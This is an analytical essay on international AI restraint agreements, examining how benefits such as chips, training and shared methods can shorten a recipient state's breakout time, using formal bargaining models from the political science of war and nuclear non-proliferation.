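# Inducements for AI restraint that build the recipient's own capacity to break out

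## How a benefit can shorten the path to breakout

In a restraint agreement, one state, the recipient, forgoes developing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) in return for benefits. The provider of those benefits would usually be a state that leads in AI, acting with its companies. States have used roughly similar bargains in nuclear diplomacy since the 1950s, and several writers have recently proposed AI versions. A difficulty with these proposals is that many of the benefits a recipient would want most, such as advanced chips and technical training, are also inputs to the technology it has promised not to build.

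Suppose a middle-income country with a national AI program promises not to train frontier models. In return, a leading AI state sends it 20,000 advanced chips for its hospitals, universities and ministries, and teaches several hundred of its engineers to run them. Even if both governments are sincere, five years later the country has data centers and people who can keep a large cluster working, which it lacked when it signed. If a new government then decides to build a frontier model, it starts much closer to the goal than its predecessor did.

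Breakout means leaving the agreement, openly or in secret, to build the forgone technology. Breakout time is how long the recipient would need to build it after deciding to do so. The measure comes from arms control. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb, so that other states would have time to notice a violation and respond. *AI breakout time* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes the same measure for a pause in AI development. It sets a target of two to three years because estimates of AI progress are very uncertain, and the longer target should still leave about a year if an estimate is wrong.

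How much a benefit shortens breakout time depends partly on what happens when the provider stops supplying it. Retained benefits, such as chips in the recipient's own buildings and its engineers' skills, stay with the recipient, while recurring benefits, such as hosted access to an AI model or an annual payment, end. A benefit can be an input to frontier AI without being retained. For example, a recipient can use cloud computing credits to rent chips in someone else's data center and train a model, but the provider can close the account.

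### What a provider can share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), divides the possible benefits into three categories: the resources used to develop AI, access to finished AI systems, and the money that AI earns. Much of the report concerns economic growth and technological independence in poorer countries, and rewarding states for joining safety agreements is one of several motives it discusses for sharing benefits. The table takes its categories and examples from the report, and the last two columns apply the distinctions made above.

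| Category | Examples | Input to frontier AI? | What stays if supply stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development resources | Chips, cloud credits, technical training, data, training methods | Yes, directly | Chips, skills, data and methods stay; cloud access ends |
| Access to AI systems | Applications, paid connections to hosted models, downloadable models | In part | Downloaded models stay; hosted access ends |
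| Financial proceeds | Shares of company profits or tax revenue, grants from a global fund | Indirectly, through what the money buys | Money already paid stays; later payments end |

Development resources raise the problem most directly. Compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems, is attractive to recipients because it is flexible. Dennis and colleagues point out that the same chips can train a new model, adapt an existing one or power a local application. That flexibility also makes compute useful for breakout. The form of delivery matters a good deal because a provider can scale cloud access up or down or withdraw it, but cannot do the same with chips it has already shipped.

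Access to finished systems is mostly safer, but a state can still use a strong model to speed up its own AI research, or distill it, which means training a weaker model on its outputs. Money is the most flexible benefit, because it can pay for roads or, if someone will sell them, for chips.

Dennis and colleagues note that building advanced AI takes compute, talent, data and methods together, so a large amount of one may be worth little alone. Any estimate of the danger therefore has to account for what the recipient already has. A shipment of chips shortens the path less than the number of chips suggests if the country has few engineers, but could shorten it greatly if the country lacks only chips.

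### The arithmetic of breakout time

A simple formula shows how different benefits act:

breakout time = (capacity required − capacity held) / yearly gain in capacity

Suppose, for illustration, that frontier AI requires 100 units of capacity, and that the recipient has 40 and adds 10 a year on its own. It would then reach breakout in six years.

| Benefit received | Required | Held | Yearly gain | Breakout time |
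|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 40 | 10 | 6 years |
| Grant of 20 units | 100 | 60 | 10 | 4 years |
| Training that doubles the yearly gain | 100 | 40 | 20 | 3 years |
| Grant and training | 100 | 60 | 20 | 2 years |
| Grant, training and shared methods | 80 | 60 | 20 | 1 year |

A more efficient training method also lowers the capacity the recipient needs, from 100 to 80 in the last row.

Separately, the grant saves two of the six years and the training saves three. Together they save four years rather than five, leaving two, because the grant removes a third of the gap and the training halves the time needed to close whatever gap is left. The same grant therefore saves more years for a slow-moving recipient than for a fast-moving one.

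The formula for an open breakout should count only the part of the grant that the recipient keeps. If the 20 units are rented and the provider shuts them off the day the recipient leaves, the recipient has 40 units again and needs six years to break out. In a secret breakout, the rented units still count until the provider notices.

Breakout time can also shrink while everyone complies. If the agreement forbids frontier training but lets general capacity grow, the recipient that received nothing holds 70 units after three years, and its breakout time has fallen from six years to three. The recipient that received the training holds 100 units by then, and its breakout time is zero. A provider that checks breakout time only at signing will miss most of the training's effect.

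*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) derives a similar effect from a fuller model, in which a leading and a following country both agree to pause. At the start, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Compute doubles every six months during the pause, so by month 24 the follower would need only 5.74 months, although neither country's AI has advanced. In another case, a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The model doesn't include payments in chips, and its inputs are scenario assumptions rather than measurements of any country. Still, the comparison gives some idea of how much a very large transfer of compute could help a state that already has what else it needs to break out.

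The simple formula treats capacity as a single quantity, although chips without engineers may add little. It also assumes a steady rate of gain. *AI breakout time* argues that AI progress speeds up because each generation of models helps researchers build the next, so going from 80% to 100% of the way takes less time than going from 60% to 80%. If that is right, the formula overstates the breakout time of a state that is already close. Diminishing returns to chips have the opposite effect. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress at a given level of capability.

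The formula also assumes a fixed target. That suits an agreement that forbids AI above a set level, or one in which every leading state pauses. If the provider keeps advancing and the recipient wants to match it, the requirement rises each year. If it rises by 10 units a year, as fast as the recipient gains, the recipient never catches up, even with the grant of 20 units. Training that doubles the recipient's yearly gain lets it catch up in six years. When the target keeps rising, anything that raises the rate of gain matters more than a one-time supply of equipment.

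The six-year figure applies to a country well behind the leaders. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of those of China, the next closest state. Even a modest benefit could close a large share of that gap for a recipient in China's position.

Whether the recipient takes a shorter path to breakout depends on its breakout value, which is what breaking out now is worth to it after costs and expected punishment. Benefits can raise or lower this value. Dennis and colleagues note that a credible promise to share the gains from AI makes losing the race less harmful, which gives a lagging state a reason to stay out of it. They also cite modeling by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe which suggests that sharing particular technologies can narrow the gap between leader and laggard enough to draw in a state that would otherwise not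 have raced. A bargain can also fail because of a related commitment problem, in which one side will later have both the power and the incentive to break its promise.

### The nuclear bargain and two AI proposals

The proposals for AI borrow from a nuclear bargain that President Eisenhower outlined in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Countries would receive peaceful nuclear technology and expertise in exchange for accepting international oversight and limits on weapons development. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear facilities to check that states comply with agreed safeguards. The later Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars its parties from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to states that IAEA safeguards do not cover. *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, co-written by Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University, credits the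 initiative with helping to create these institutions but also finds that it accelerated the spread of nuclear weapons in some cases. It argues that the bargain may not carry over easily to AI, which has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade material at which to draw the line.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a framework led by the United States and its democratic allies and open to most states willing to keep its terms. Members would regulate frontier AI within their borders to prevent catastrophes, and would coordinate export controls and other measures to keep high-risk systems away from non-members. The states that gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with members in the Global South. Recipients could choose among subsidized access to frontier models, help adapting them to local needs, dedicated capacity to run them, domestic capacity-building, and cash.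 A member that broke the terms would be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software.

O'Keefe points out that expulsion stops future deliveries but does not undo past ones. If a benefit is badly designed, a recipient could defect and keep the compute and the model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. Benefits therefore have to strengthen the recipient and also withstand its defection. O'Keefe leaves open how to design such benefits, and the answer may decide whether the framework is viable.

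The second proposal offers chips as the reward. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a Secure Chips Agreement whose parties would refuse to export large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips to any state that fails to meet certain safeguards. A new International AI Agency would help write the safeguards and monitor compliance. States could buy chips in bulk once they met the safeguards, even if they had failed before. The plan would start with a registry that gives each chip a unique identity, then add audits of who holds the chips, then security features on the chips, and finally the refusal to supply states outside the system. It needs only a few active participants, because the key companies in the supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield concedes that the plan would encourage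 smuggling and homegrown chip industries, and that excluded states might resent it as they have resented the NPT.

A state keeps the chips it has imported, so the Secure Chips Agreement could help the states it is meant to restrain to break out. Belfield argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because new generations make old ones obsolete within months or years, so a state that loses its supply soon cannot compete at the frontier. This argument is persuasive when the recipient is trying to keep up with an advancing frontier. It is much weaker when the agreement forbids a fixed level of capability, or when the leading states have paused too, because older chips then remain nearly as useful for breakout.

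Both proposals would let members develop frontier AI under supervision, whereas a restraint agreement asks the recipient not to develop it at all. A state that gives up more will presumably want more in return, and the more it receives, the worse the problem of retained benefits becomes.

### No agreement to study yet

As of early December 2026, no state has accepted a ban on developing frontier AI in return for benefits of this kind, though the United States and China have come closer to discussing limits than before. Their leaders agreed in September to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In Shenzhen on November 19, shortly after Washington tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026).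 They also agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, though *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side had explained how this would work. None of these accounts describes a trade of chips or training for restraint.

More ambitious deals have not been agreed. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will reject any deal that fixes it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes international proposals for governing compute, including Belfield's, as conceptual or in early negotiation. Offers to build capacity are nonetheless part of the current debate. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), for example,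 recommends controlled flows of compute, algorithms and data across borders so that developing countries can leap ahead technologically.

The evidence on whether such inducements undermine restraint is indirect. Formal models show what follows if states bargain in a particular way, and they are only as reliable as their assumptions about payoffs and punishments. Case histories and statistical studies of civilian nuclear assistance cover governments that actually received reactors and training, but nuclear technology differs from AI. Observations of how chips, skills and AI models have spread do concern AI, but most of the countries involved had promised nothing in return.

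## Models in which the payment shifts power

Political scientists developed the idea of the commitment problem to explain war. Fighting destroys lives and wealth, so if two governments agree about who would probably win, some settlement should leave both better off than a war would. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), showed that they may fight anyway if one of them is growing stronger. That state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, but no court can enforce the promise, and once the state is stronger it will have an incentive to demand more.

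In the model, two states divide a territory in every period. State A has a probability p1 of winning a war now and a higher probability p2 from the next period on. State B can attack now or accept A's terms. Both states discount the future: with a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff in the next period counts for 90% of the same payoff now. If δ is the discount factor and c is B's cost of war, B attacks when

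δp2 − p1 > c(1 − δ)²

Suppose A's chance of winning a war will rise from 30% to 60% in the next period. Controlling the whole territory is worth 1 per period, so controlling it forever is worth 10 at a discount factor of 0.9. If fighting reduces B's payoff by 2, attacking now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5 to B. The most A can give B in this period is the whole territory, worth 1. From the next period on, A will leave B only what B could get by fighting then, which is 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2, or 1.8 when discounted to the present. Peace is worth at most 2.8 to B, so B attacks.

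Fearon argues that a declining state, B, fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it understands the motives of its rival, A, perfectly and is quite sure that A will never invade.

Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), found that one mechanism explains several kinds of bargaining failure, including preventive war and disputes over strategic territory. Bargaining fails when power shifts in a single period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by not fighting. If war would destroy a share d of everything at stake and both states are patient, one state's chance of winning has to rise by more than d/(1 − d). For example, if war would destroy 20% of the stakes, a shift of more than 25 percentage points makes war certain in the model. If the same shift is spread over several periods, a deal may still be possible.

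In a restraint agreement, the recipient grows stronger and the provider loses part of its lead. The recipient could threaten breakout to get a larger payment. The provider could refuse without going to war by ending the agreement, imposing sanctions or sabotaging data centers while it was still well ahead. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the more extreme case of a state approaching superintelligence, and argues that there is a significant risk that a rival would attack first.

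### When the thing conceded is a source of strength

In the 1995 model, power shifts for reasons outside the bargain, such as economic growth. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models power shifts caused by the bargain itself, which is much closer to the situation of a provider that pays in chips.

Two states again divide a territory. In each period state 1 demands a share x, and state 2 either accepts or goes to war. The function p(x) gives state 1's chance of winning a war if it held the share x in the previous period. The odds depend on the previous period's share because a state needs time to turn new land into military strength. State 2 can therefore resist a demand at the current odds, but if it accepts, it will face the next demand at worse odds.

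Fearon proves that state 2 makes a long series of small concessions rather than fighting at once, provided that p is continuous, meaning that a small enough transfer always has a small effect on the odds. State 1 can then find a demand that leaves state 2 indifferent between accepting and fighting, and it prefers making that demand to starting a costly war.

The simplest case is p(x) = x, where a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory. State 1 then gains c(1 − δ)² in every period, where c is state 2's cost of war and δ is the discount factor. With c = 1 and δ = 0.9, that is 1% of the territory per period. If the territory had no effect on power, state 2 would concede c(1 − δ), or 10%, immediately and nothing afterwards. State 2 therefore concedes much less at first when the territory strengthens its rival, but far more in the end. A provider in this position would hand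 over chips more slowly than cash of the same value, and would still face demands for chips long after a dispute over cash had been settled.

How far the concessions go depends on the slope of p around an even division. With a war cost of 0.5 and the same discount factor, a slope of 0.5 means that an extra 10% of the territory adds five points to the chance of winning. State 1's share then moves toward 60% whether it starts at 40% or 50%, because each concession shifts less power than the one before, and the two sides reach a stable balance. If the slope is 2 instead, there is a tipping point at 45%. State 1 keeps gaining until state 2 disappears if it starts at 50%, but if it starts at 40%, it has to make concessions itself until it has almost nothing left.

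Fearon shows that this broad pattern holds under almost any bargaining procedure in which both sides can fight in every period, although the outcome may depend on the procedure when the two sides are nearly equal. The steep case is the worrying one for restraint agreements. A weak recipient poses little danger at first because the provider can dictate terms. But a benefit that builds the recipient's capacity might carry it past the tipping point, after which each concession would make the next demand harder to refuse.

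War becomes possible in this model if p jumps. If holding the far bank of a river makes a successful invasion much easier, state 2 may fight rather than concede even a narrow strip of land there, because it knows that state 1 will exploit the advantage. Fearon's example is the Winter War of 1939. Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have considered necessary for the defense of Leningrad, in large part because the Finns expected him to use the islands to press for more.

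State 1 must also be dissatisfied, meaning it would rather fight than live with the present division forever, and state 2 must care enough about the future. If both conditions hold, a jump of any size can cause war in Fearon's version. Powell points out that this depends on treating the cost of war as a fixed sum, which becomes trivial next to an endless stream of benefits when states are very patient. If war instead destroys a share of the stream, the jump has to be at least d/(1 − d), as before. For a war that destroys a tenth of the stakes, that is 11 percentage points. For one that destroys half, it is 100 points, a jump from no chance of winning to certain victory.

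### Which AI benefits come in small steps

In the AI case, x can stand for the recipient's chips, skills and methods, and p(x) for its chance of a successful breakout. No one has measured p(x), so classifying benefits as smooth or sudden is a matter of judgment.

Small batches of chips seem to shift power smoothly when the recipient already runs large clusters, since each batch adds only a little to what it could train. So do cloud credits and most technical courses. A provider can supply these in installments and stop if it sees something worrying. Fearon's results suggest that the usual problem will be a gradual rise in what the recipient can demand, rather than a sudden collapse of the agreement.

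The weights of a frontier model are the clearest example of a jump in power. Delivering a tenth of them would be useless, and a recipient that has the whole file can copy it. A training method that the recipient could not have worked out alone may have a similar effect by making years of accumulated hardware useful at once.

A benefit that usually increases a recipient's power gradually can increase it suddenly, depending on what the recipient already has. Even an ordinary shipment of chips may supply the last input that a country was missing. A provider therefore cannot tell from the benefit alone whether its effect will be gradual or sudden. Splitting a shipment into installments also helps less than it seems to if a later installment supplies that missing input.

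### When to stop building the recipient up

A provider that notices its payments are strengthening the recipient will probably want to stop the build-up. Whether it can do so safely depends on how far the build-up has gone. The numbers that follow are hypothetical.

A recurring benefit, such as hosted access to a model, is worth 10 a period to the recipient. With a discount factor of 0.9, receiving it forever is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. Breakout value is 60 at signing (period 0) and rises by 5 a period because the provider also supplies retained benefits, such as training.

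Suppose the provider ends the training in period t but keeps paying the 10. The value of breaking out then stops rising at 60 + 5t. The recipient stays if this is at most the 100 it gets by staying, so the provider can end the training as late as period 8 without prompting a breakout.

If the training continues, the recipient may wait even when breakout value is above 100, because leaving later will be worth more. Let V be breakout value now. Leaving gives the recipient V. Waiting one period gives it 10 now and the chance to leave with V + 5 in the next period, for a total of 10 + 0.9(V + 5). The two choices are equal when

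V = 10 + 0.9V + 0.9 × 5

0.1V = 14.5

V = 145

The recipient gains 14.5 by waiting, from the payment and the extra training, and loses a tenth of the breakout value, V. The gain stays fixed while the loss grows with V, so waiting is worthwhile only until period 17, when V reaches 145.

Between these two dates, the provider can delay breakout but cannot prevent it at the current payment. In period 12, for example, breakout value is 120. If the provider ends the training, staying is worth only 100 and the recipient leaves at once. If the provider continues, the recipient stays for another five periods and then leaves with a breakout value of 145. An agreement in this stretch may look stable because the recipient complies fully and has good reason to, but the build-up only postpones the breakout.

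If the recurring benefit is r and the build-up is g per period, the threshold is r/(1 − δ) if the build-up stops and (r + δg)/(1 − δ) if it continues. The table applies these formulas with the same discount factor and starting breakout value.

| Recurring benefit | Build-up per period | Last period in which stopping is safe | Period of breakout if the build-up continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 8 | 17 |
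| 12 | 5 | 12 | 21 |
| 15 | 5 | 18 | 27 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 29 |

Each extra unit of recurring benefit raises both thresholds by 10, which delays both dates by two periods. It does not shorten the dangerous stretch, which lasts nine periods in every row. A slower build-up delays that stretch considerably but doesn't shorten it either. Raising the expected punishment works the same way as raising the payment. A punishment that lowers breakout value by 20 delays both dates by four periods.

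The provider can pay the recipient enough to stay. In period 12, it could end the training and raise the recurring benefit from 10 to 12, which makes staying worth 120. One period later, it would need to raise the benefit to 12.5. Each period of delay adds 0.5 to the payment the provider must make every period from then on. If it never ends the training, it must keep raising the payment by 0.5 every period after period 17.

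All of this assumes that breakout value keeps rising. If it levels off below 100, perhaps because old chips lose value as better ones are made, the recipient never has a reason to leave. The danger comes from retained benefits that accumulate faster than they lose value.

### Paying a state not to build

The illustration takes breakout value as given. William Spaniel (2019), in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, derived the price of restraint from the bargain itself. In Spaniel's model, a rising state can pay to build nuclear weapons, and a declining state can make concessions or start a preventive war. There are three outcomes:

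- If the threat of preventive war is credible, the rising state does not build, and it gets no concessions.
- If building costs too much, it does not build either, and again gets nothing.
- In between, the declining state immediately offers concessions that match the value of the weapons program, and the rising state accepts them.

These deals last because each side would lose by ending them. If the concessions stop, the rising state starts building, and the money it spends is lost to both. As long as it doesn't build, the two states can share the money saved.

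The price of restraint depends on the cost of building weapons. Suppose the rising state gets 20 per period without weapons and would get 30 per period with them, starting one period after it builds. With a discount factor of 0.9, building is worth 20 + 0.9 × 300 = 290, minus the cost of building. A steady payment is worth ten times its amount per period, so the rising state accepts a payment per period equal to one-tenth of what building is worth.

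| Cost of building | Value of building | Payment needed per period | Provider's total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 200 | 20 | 90 |
| 50 | 240 | 24 | 50 |
| 30 | 260 | 26 | 30 |
| 0 | 290 | 29 | 0 |

If building costs 90, the rising state gets no more than the 20 it would have had anyway. As the cost falls, the payment rises. The provider's saving always equals the cost of building, because in this example the provider makes the offers and keeps the whole surplus.

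*Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, covers the case at the bottom of the table, where building costs too little. Building would give the rising state so much bargaining power that its rival no longer wants to make concessions and may prefer to attack. The rising state therefore does best when building costs little enough to make its threat credible, but enough that it would rather not build. *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (Spaniel 2016) concludes that a rising state can sometimes gain by raising its own cost of going nuclear. In the example, a state whose cost is zero might face an attack, while one whose cost is 50 collects an extra 4 a period.

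Benefits that build capacity raise the payment the recipient can demand here. If a provider pays the 4 as engineering courses, and these cut the cost of building from 50 to 30, the recipient can ask for 6. Enough such courses would leave the provider with nothing to gain from the deal. A recipient that understood this might prefer benefits that do not help it break out, or might accept inspections and hardware limits that make breakout more expensive. Both sides could then be better off, a more hopeful result than any in Fearon's models.

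But Spaniel also finds that a rising state has a reason to build while it still can if it expects to lose that ability, because it knows its rival will then stop paying. A recipient that expected to lose every route to frontier AI would be in the same position. The provider's promise to keep paying may therefore be believable only if the recipient retains some capacity. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe reach a related conclusion about sharing technology through a different argument. The models therefore favor a recipient that could still break out, but would find it expensive, over one that is as weak as possible.

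### Why a generous late deal can spoil an early one

Spaniel's deals come at the start of the bargaining. Muhammet Bas and Coe, in *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), ask when during a nuclear program two states can strike a deal. They find that a deal is possible only if costly conflict would otherwise follow. A deal is most likely early, when the program is rudimentary, or late, when the program seems close to success.

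*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) helps to explain why early deals rest on the threat of sanctions and late ones on the threat of immediate conflict. In the model, if there is no deal, the rival watches the nuclear program and waits to attack until success seems imminent. By then the rival's threat is at its most credible, but the state with the program has more to give up, so a late deal has to be more generous. A state that expects such an offer will refuse an early deal and continue its program. Bas and Coe tested these predictions against the record of deals over nuclear programs and found support for them.

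Aid that speeds up the program should make an early deal harder to reach, because it shortens the wait for a more generous one. Suppose an early deal is worth 100 to the state now and a late deal is worth 150 in four periods. At a discount factor of 0.9, the late deal is worth about 98 today, so the state signs the early one. If outside help saves one period, the late deal is worth about 109 today, and the state waits. This example leaves out the cost of the program and the risk of an attack in the meantime, both of which favor signing early.

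The same logic applies after a recipient has signed. If the early deal provides training that would also speed up a resumed program, the recipient can take the training, leave the deal, and reach the late stage sooner than it could have from the start. It may also end up in the middle stage, where, according to the theory, the two sides are unlikely to reach a new agreement. A provider that wants an early deal to last has to avoid giving help that moves the recipient toward a late one. It could also try to make the late deal less attractive, but it would have to commit to refusing to offer generous terms when refusal might lead to conflict.

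### Can states bargain over the shift itself?

An obvious objection to all these models is that if a shift in power ruins the bargain, the rising state could agree to gain less. Fearon noted in 1995 that a rising state may want to transfer away some sources of its new strength to avoid being attacked. Chadefaux (2011) turned this idea into a general result in *Bargaining over power*.

In this model, an offer divides both the territory and the resources that determine who would win a war. Because states can bargain over both, every equilibrium is peaceful, however large or rapid the expected shift in power. The rising state gives up enough resources now to make its promises credible later. Chadefaux gives historical examples of such bargains, including the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the United States destroyed 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones to ease fears about its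 growing fleet.

A recipient of AI benefits could do something similar. If training made its engineers more capable, it could return some of its chips or agree to receive fewer. The objection is strongest for hardware, because inspectors can count it and the recipient can give it back.

Chadefaux concedes that states usually can't give up training, experience or knowledge, but argues that these mostly matter in combination with material capabilities. If power is M^a × I^(1 − a), where M is material capability, I is immaterial capability and a is the weight on material capability, a state can offset any gain in I by reducing M.

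The formula can be used to calculate how many chips a recipient would have to give up to offset the knowledge it gains. If chips and knowledge have equal weight, a recipient whose knowledge doubles has to give up half its chips to stay at the same level. If chips have a weight of only one-quarter, it has to give up seven-eighths of them. This offset is always possible in theory, but it may take away most of the civilian computing the recipient joined the agreement to get.

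Returning chips is also easy to reverse. A recipient that has returned half its chips but kept its knowledge needs only to buy, rent or smuggle chips to become more capable than it was at signing. Chadefaux's reply therefore holds for knowledge only as long as the recipient cannot quickly replace the hardware. This may be the case for a country that depends on a few foreign suppliers, but it is less likely for one with its own chip industry.

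Bas and Coe give another reason for doubt in an earlier paper, *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012). They model a military technology that may spread to either state in any period, and argue that handing over other resources does little to solve the problem. A transfer made before the technology spreads changes the starting balance, but the other side still expects to lose ground later and will ask for another transfer. If the technology matters a great deal, the necessary transfers would soon threaten the survival of the state making them. After the technology has spread, the disadvantaged side can no longer back a demand for compensation with a credible threat. Their model assumes that neither state controls the spread. A provider controls what it teaches, so it can avoid the problem before it delivers the training, but probably not afterwards.

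Chadefaux identifies other limits that matter for AI. His result that bargaining stays peaceful assumes that useful goods are separate from sources of power, but the chips in a hospital's data center are both. When the two overlap, bargaining can fail if the rising state cares less about the future than the declining one. A concession to one rival may also leave a state exposed to another. For example, a recipient might return chips to satisfy the United States and then fear a neighbor that had kept its own. A later government may also value the capability its predecessor gave up as an end in itself, and rebuild it.

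### How much depends on the assumptions

Formal models are good at exposing faulty intuitions. Fearon's model shows why a state might make hundreds of concessions that each weaken it for the next round, though intuition suggests it would never make one. The models also show that a provider would need to know how sharply a benefit raises the chance of a successful breakout, how quickly the value of breakout is rising, and what would be lost in a breakout.

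These models can't be used to find those numbers for any real country, and modest changes in their assumptions can reverse a result. Fearon's states never fight when p is continuous, but Chadefaux shows that they may if one discounts the future more heavily than the other. In Powell's version, war remains costly even for patient states, and the danger from a small jump in p largely disappears. Both supporters and opponents of paying in chips could therefore cite a respectable model.

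Most of these models also assume that each state knows the other's strength. Spaniel finds that a state that is unsure of a rival's ability or past work can have good reason to offer a deal that the rival may reject in favor of building. This seems likely to be a serious problem for AI, where skill and training methods are hard to observe. In the 100/145 example, a provider that underestimates breakout value because of secret preparation may stop the build-up in what it believes is period 8 and trigger a breakout.

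A state is also not a single decision-maker. Powell shows that a governing faction may choose a war that is bad for the country if winning would help it stay in power. A government might break out for similar reasons, perhaps to please its military or a national AI company, even if the recurring benefits were worth more to the country as a whole. Case histories are needed to determine whether civilian nuclear assistance strengthened such groups, while statistics can measure how often it preceded a weapons program.

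## A model in which sharing technology sustains restraint

Spaniel's work suggested that a provider's promise to keep paying may be believable only if the recipient could still break out. Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain based on this idea in *The IAEA Solution*. A state that leads in AI keeps a rival out of the race by sharing some of its discoveries, and it keeps sharing because the rival could start racing again. The leader corresponds to the provider in a restraint agreement, and the rival, or laggard, to the recipient. Stafford and Trager marked the paper as a preliminary draft, but it is probably the most direct theoretical argument for benefits that build the recipient's capacity.

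### How the race works

Each state has a stock of AI knowledge, counted in units. The gap is the number of units by which the leader is ahead. Play proceeds in periods:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1 per period. A state that does research has a fixed chance of discovering one new unit, and the chance is the same for both states.
2. Research may also cause an accident that harms both states, whichever of them caused it.
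3. A discovery that goes beyond what either state already knows may turn out to be transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. Nobody knows in advance how many units this will take. The winner receives a prize in every later period, and the loser suffers a loss in every later period.
4. If the race continues, the state that is ahead can give the other some of its older knowledge. This knowledge carries no accident risk for the laggard because the leader has already tried it out.

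Knowledge also yields benefits before the race ends. The two states split the benefit of any unit of knowledge they both have, while the leader keeps the whole benefit of a unit that only it has. Sharing a unit therefore reduces the leader's benefit in every later period.

If neither state responds to what the other has done, they race. They can do better with a deal in which the laggard does no research and the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the laggard does any research, or the leader makes a discovery without sharing an older one, both go back to racing for good. The leader no longer has to share anything once a discovery turns out to be transformative AI.

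The leader gains because it is certain to win. The laggard gives up its chance of winning but receives a growing stock of knowledge for free. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

### Why the gap must be neither too small nor too large

Stafford and Trager work through a case with a discount factor of 0.95. Research succeeds in 40% of periods, and each discovery at the frontier has a 10% chance of being transformative AI, so a leader working alone would need 25 periods on average to reach it. Each state that does research causes accidents that lower each side's expected payoff by 0.25 per period. A unit of knowledge is worth 0.9 per period, the prize for winning is 1 per period and the loss is 4.

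The laggard defects at a gap of 1, both states cooperate at a gap of 2, and the leader defects at a gap of 3 or more. The table shows how strong each side's incentive is when the model is solved with the same values. Gains are in units of one period's research cost. The leader's column compares sharing after a discovery with keeping it and starting a race.

| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard's gain from cooperating | Leader's gain from sharing | Result |
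|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | +3.3 | Laggard races |
| 2 | 24% | +2.2 | +0.8 | Deal holds |
| 3 | 17% | +5.8 | −0.5 | Leader stops sharing |
| 4 | 12% | +7.8 | −1.3 | Leader stops sharing |

A laggard that cooperates receives 0.36 units of knowledge per period on average. If it raced, it would discover 0.40 but lose 1 to research and 0.25 to its own accidents. The extra knowledge isn't worth those losses, so its main reason to race is the chance of reaching transformative AI first. Racing is worthwhile at a 35% chance but not at 24%. The leader shares because it fears the laggard will get there first, but once its lead reaches 3, that risk is too small to justify sharing.

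In this case, the bargain holds only when the gap is 2. If the leader hands over two units after a single discovery, which is more than it promised, the gap falls from 2 to 1 and the laggard does better by racing. One secret discovery by the laggard would have the same effect. Stafford and Trager note that the bargain can hold at several gaps under some other assumptions. Counting knowledge in whole units also makes the boundaries look sharper than they would be in practice.

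More generally, the outcome depends on how valuable ordinary AI advances are. If they are worth little, a wide enough gap always prevents a race, either because the laggard gives up or because the leader shares to avoid the accidents the laggard would cause. If they are worth more, the laggard would race from any distance. The leader may then share only while the laggard is a real threat, in which case only a middle range of gaps prevents a race. If they are worth still more, no gap prevents one.

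High stakes can also help sustain the deal. When Stafford and Trager reduce the loss from 4 to 1, the laggard would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader would never offer it because it no longer fears losing enough to share. The effect depends on whose loss falls. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could credibly commit not to trample its adversaries if it gained a decisive advantage from AI, and finds this most feasible when those adversaries are unsure of American intentions. In the worked case, such a commitment might cut the laggard's loss to 1 while leaving the leader's at 4. The deal would then hold at gaps of 1 and 2, which would give the leader some room for error.

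Stafford and Trager see a similar middle range in the history of the NPT. Several non-nuclear states were close enough to a bomb to worry the superpowers, which added guarantees of access to peaceful nuclear technology to the treaty after those states objected to the first draft. Dane Swango, whose work they discuss, rejects this reading because the United States had not committed to helping states that renounced weapons and did help some that stayed outside the treaty. The comparison is also loose because the nuclear powers had already won their race, whereas the leader in the model can still lose.

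### Why cash can fail where sharing works

Money doesn't directly move the laggard closer to the leader, which makes it seem safer to give than knowledge but may also make a promise to keep paying hard to believe. In an extension of the model, the leader pays cash and shares no knowledge, so the gap widens with every discovery. As the gap widens, the laggard's threat to race weakens, and the leader has less reason to pay.

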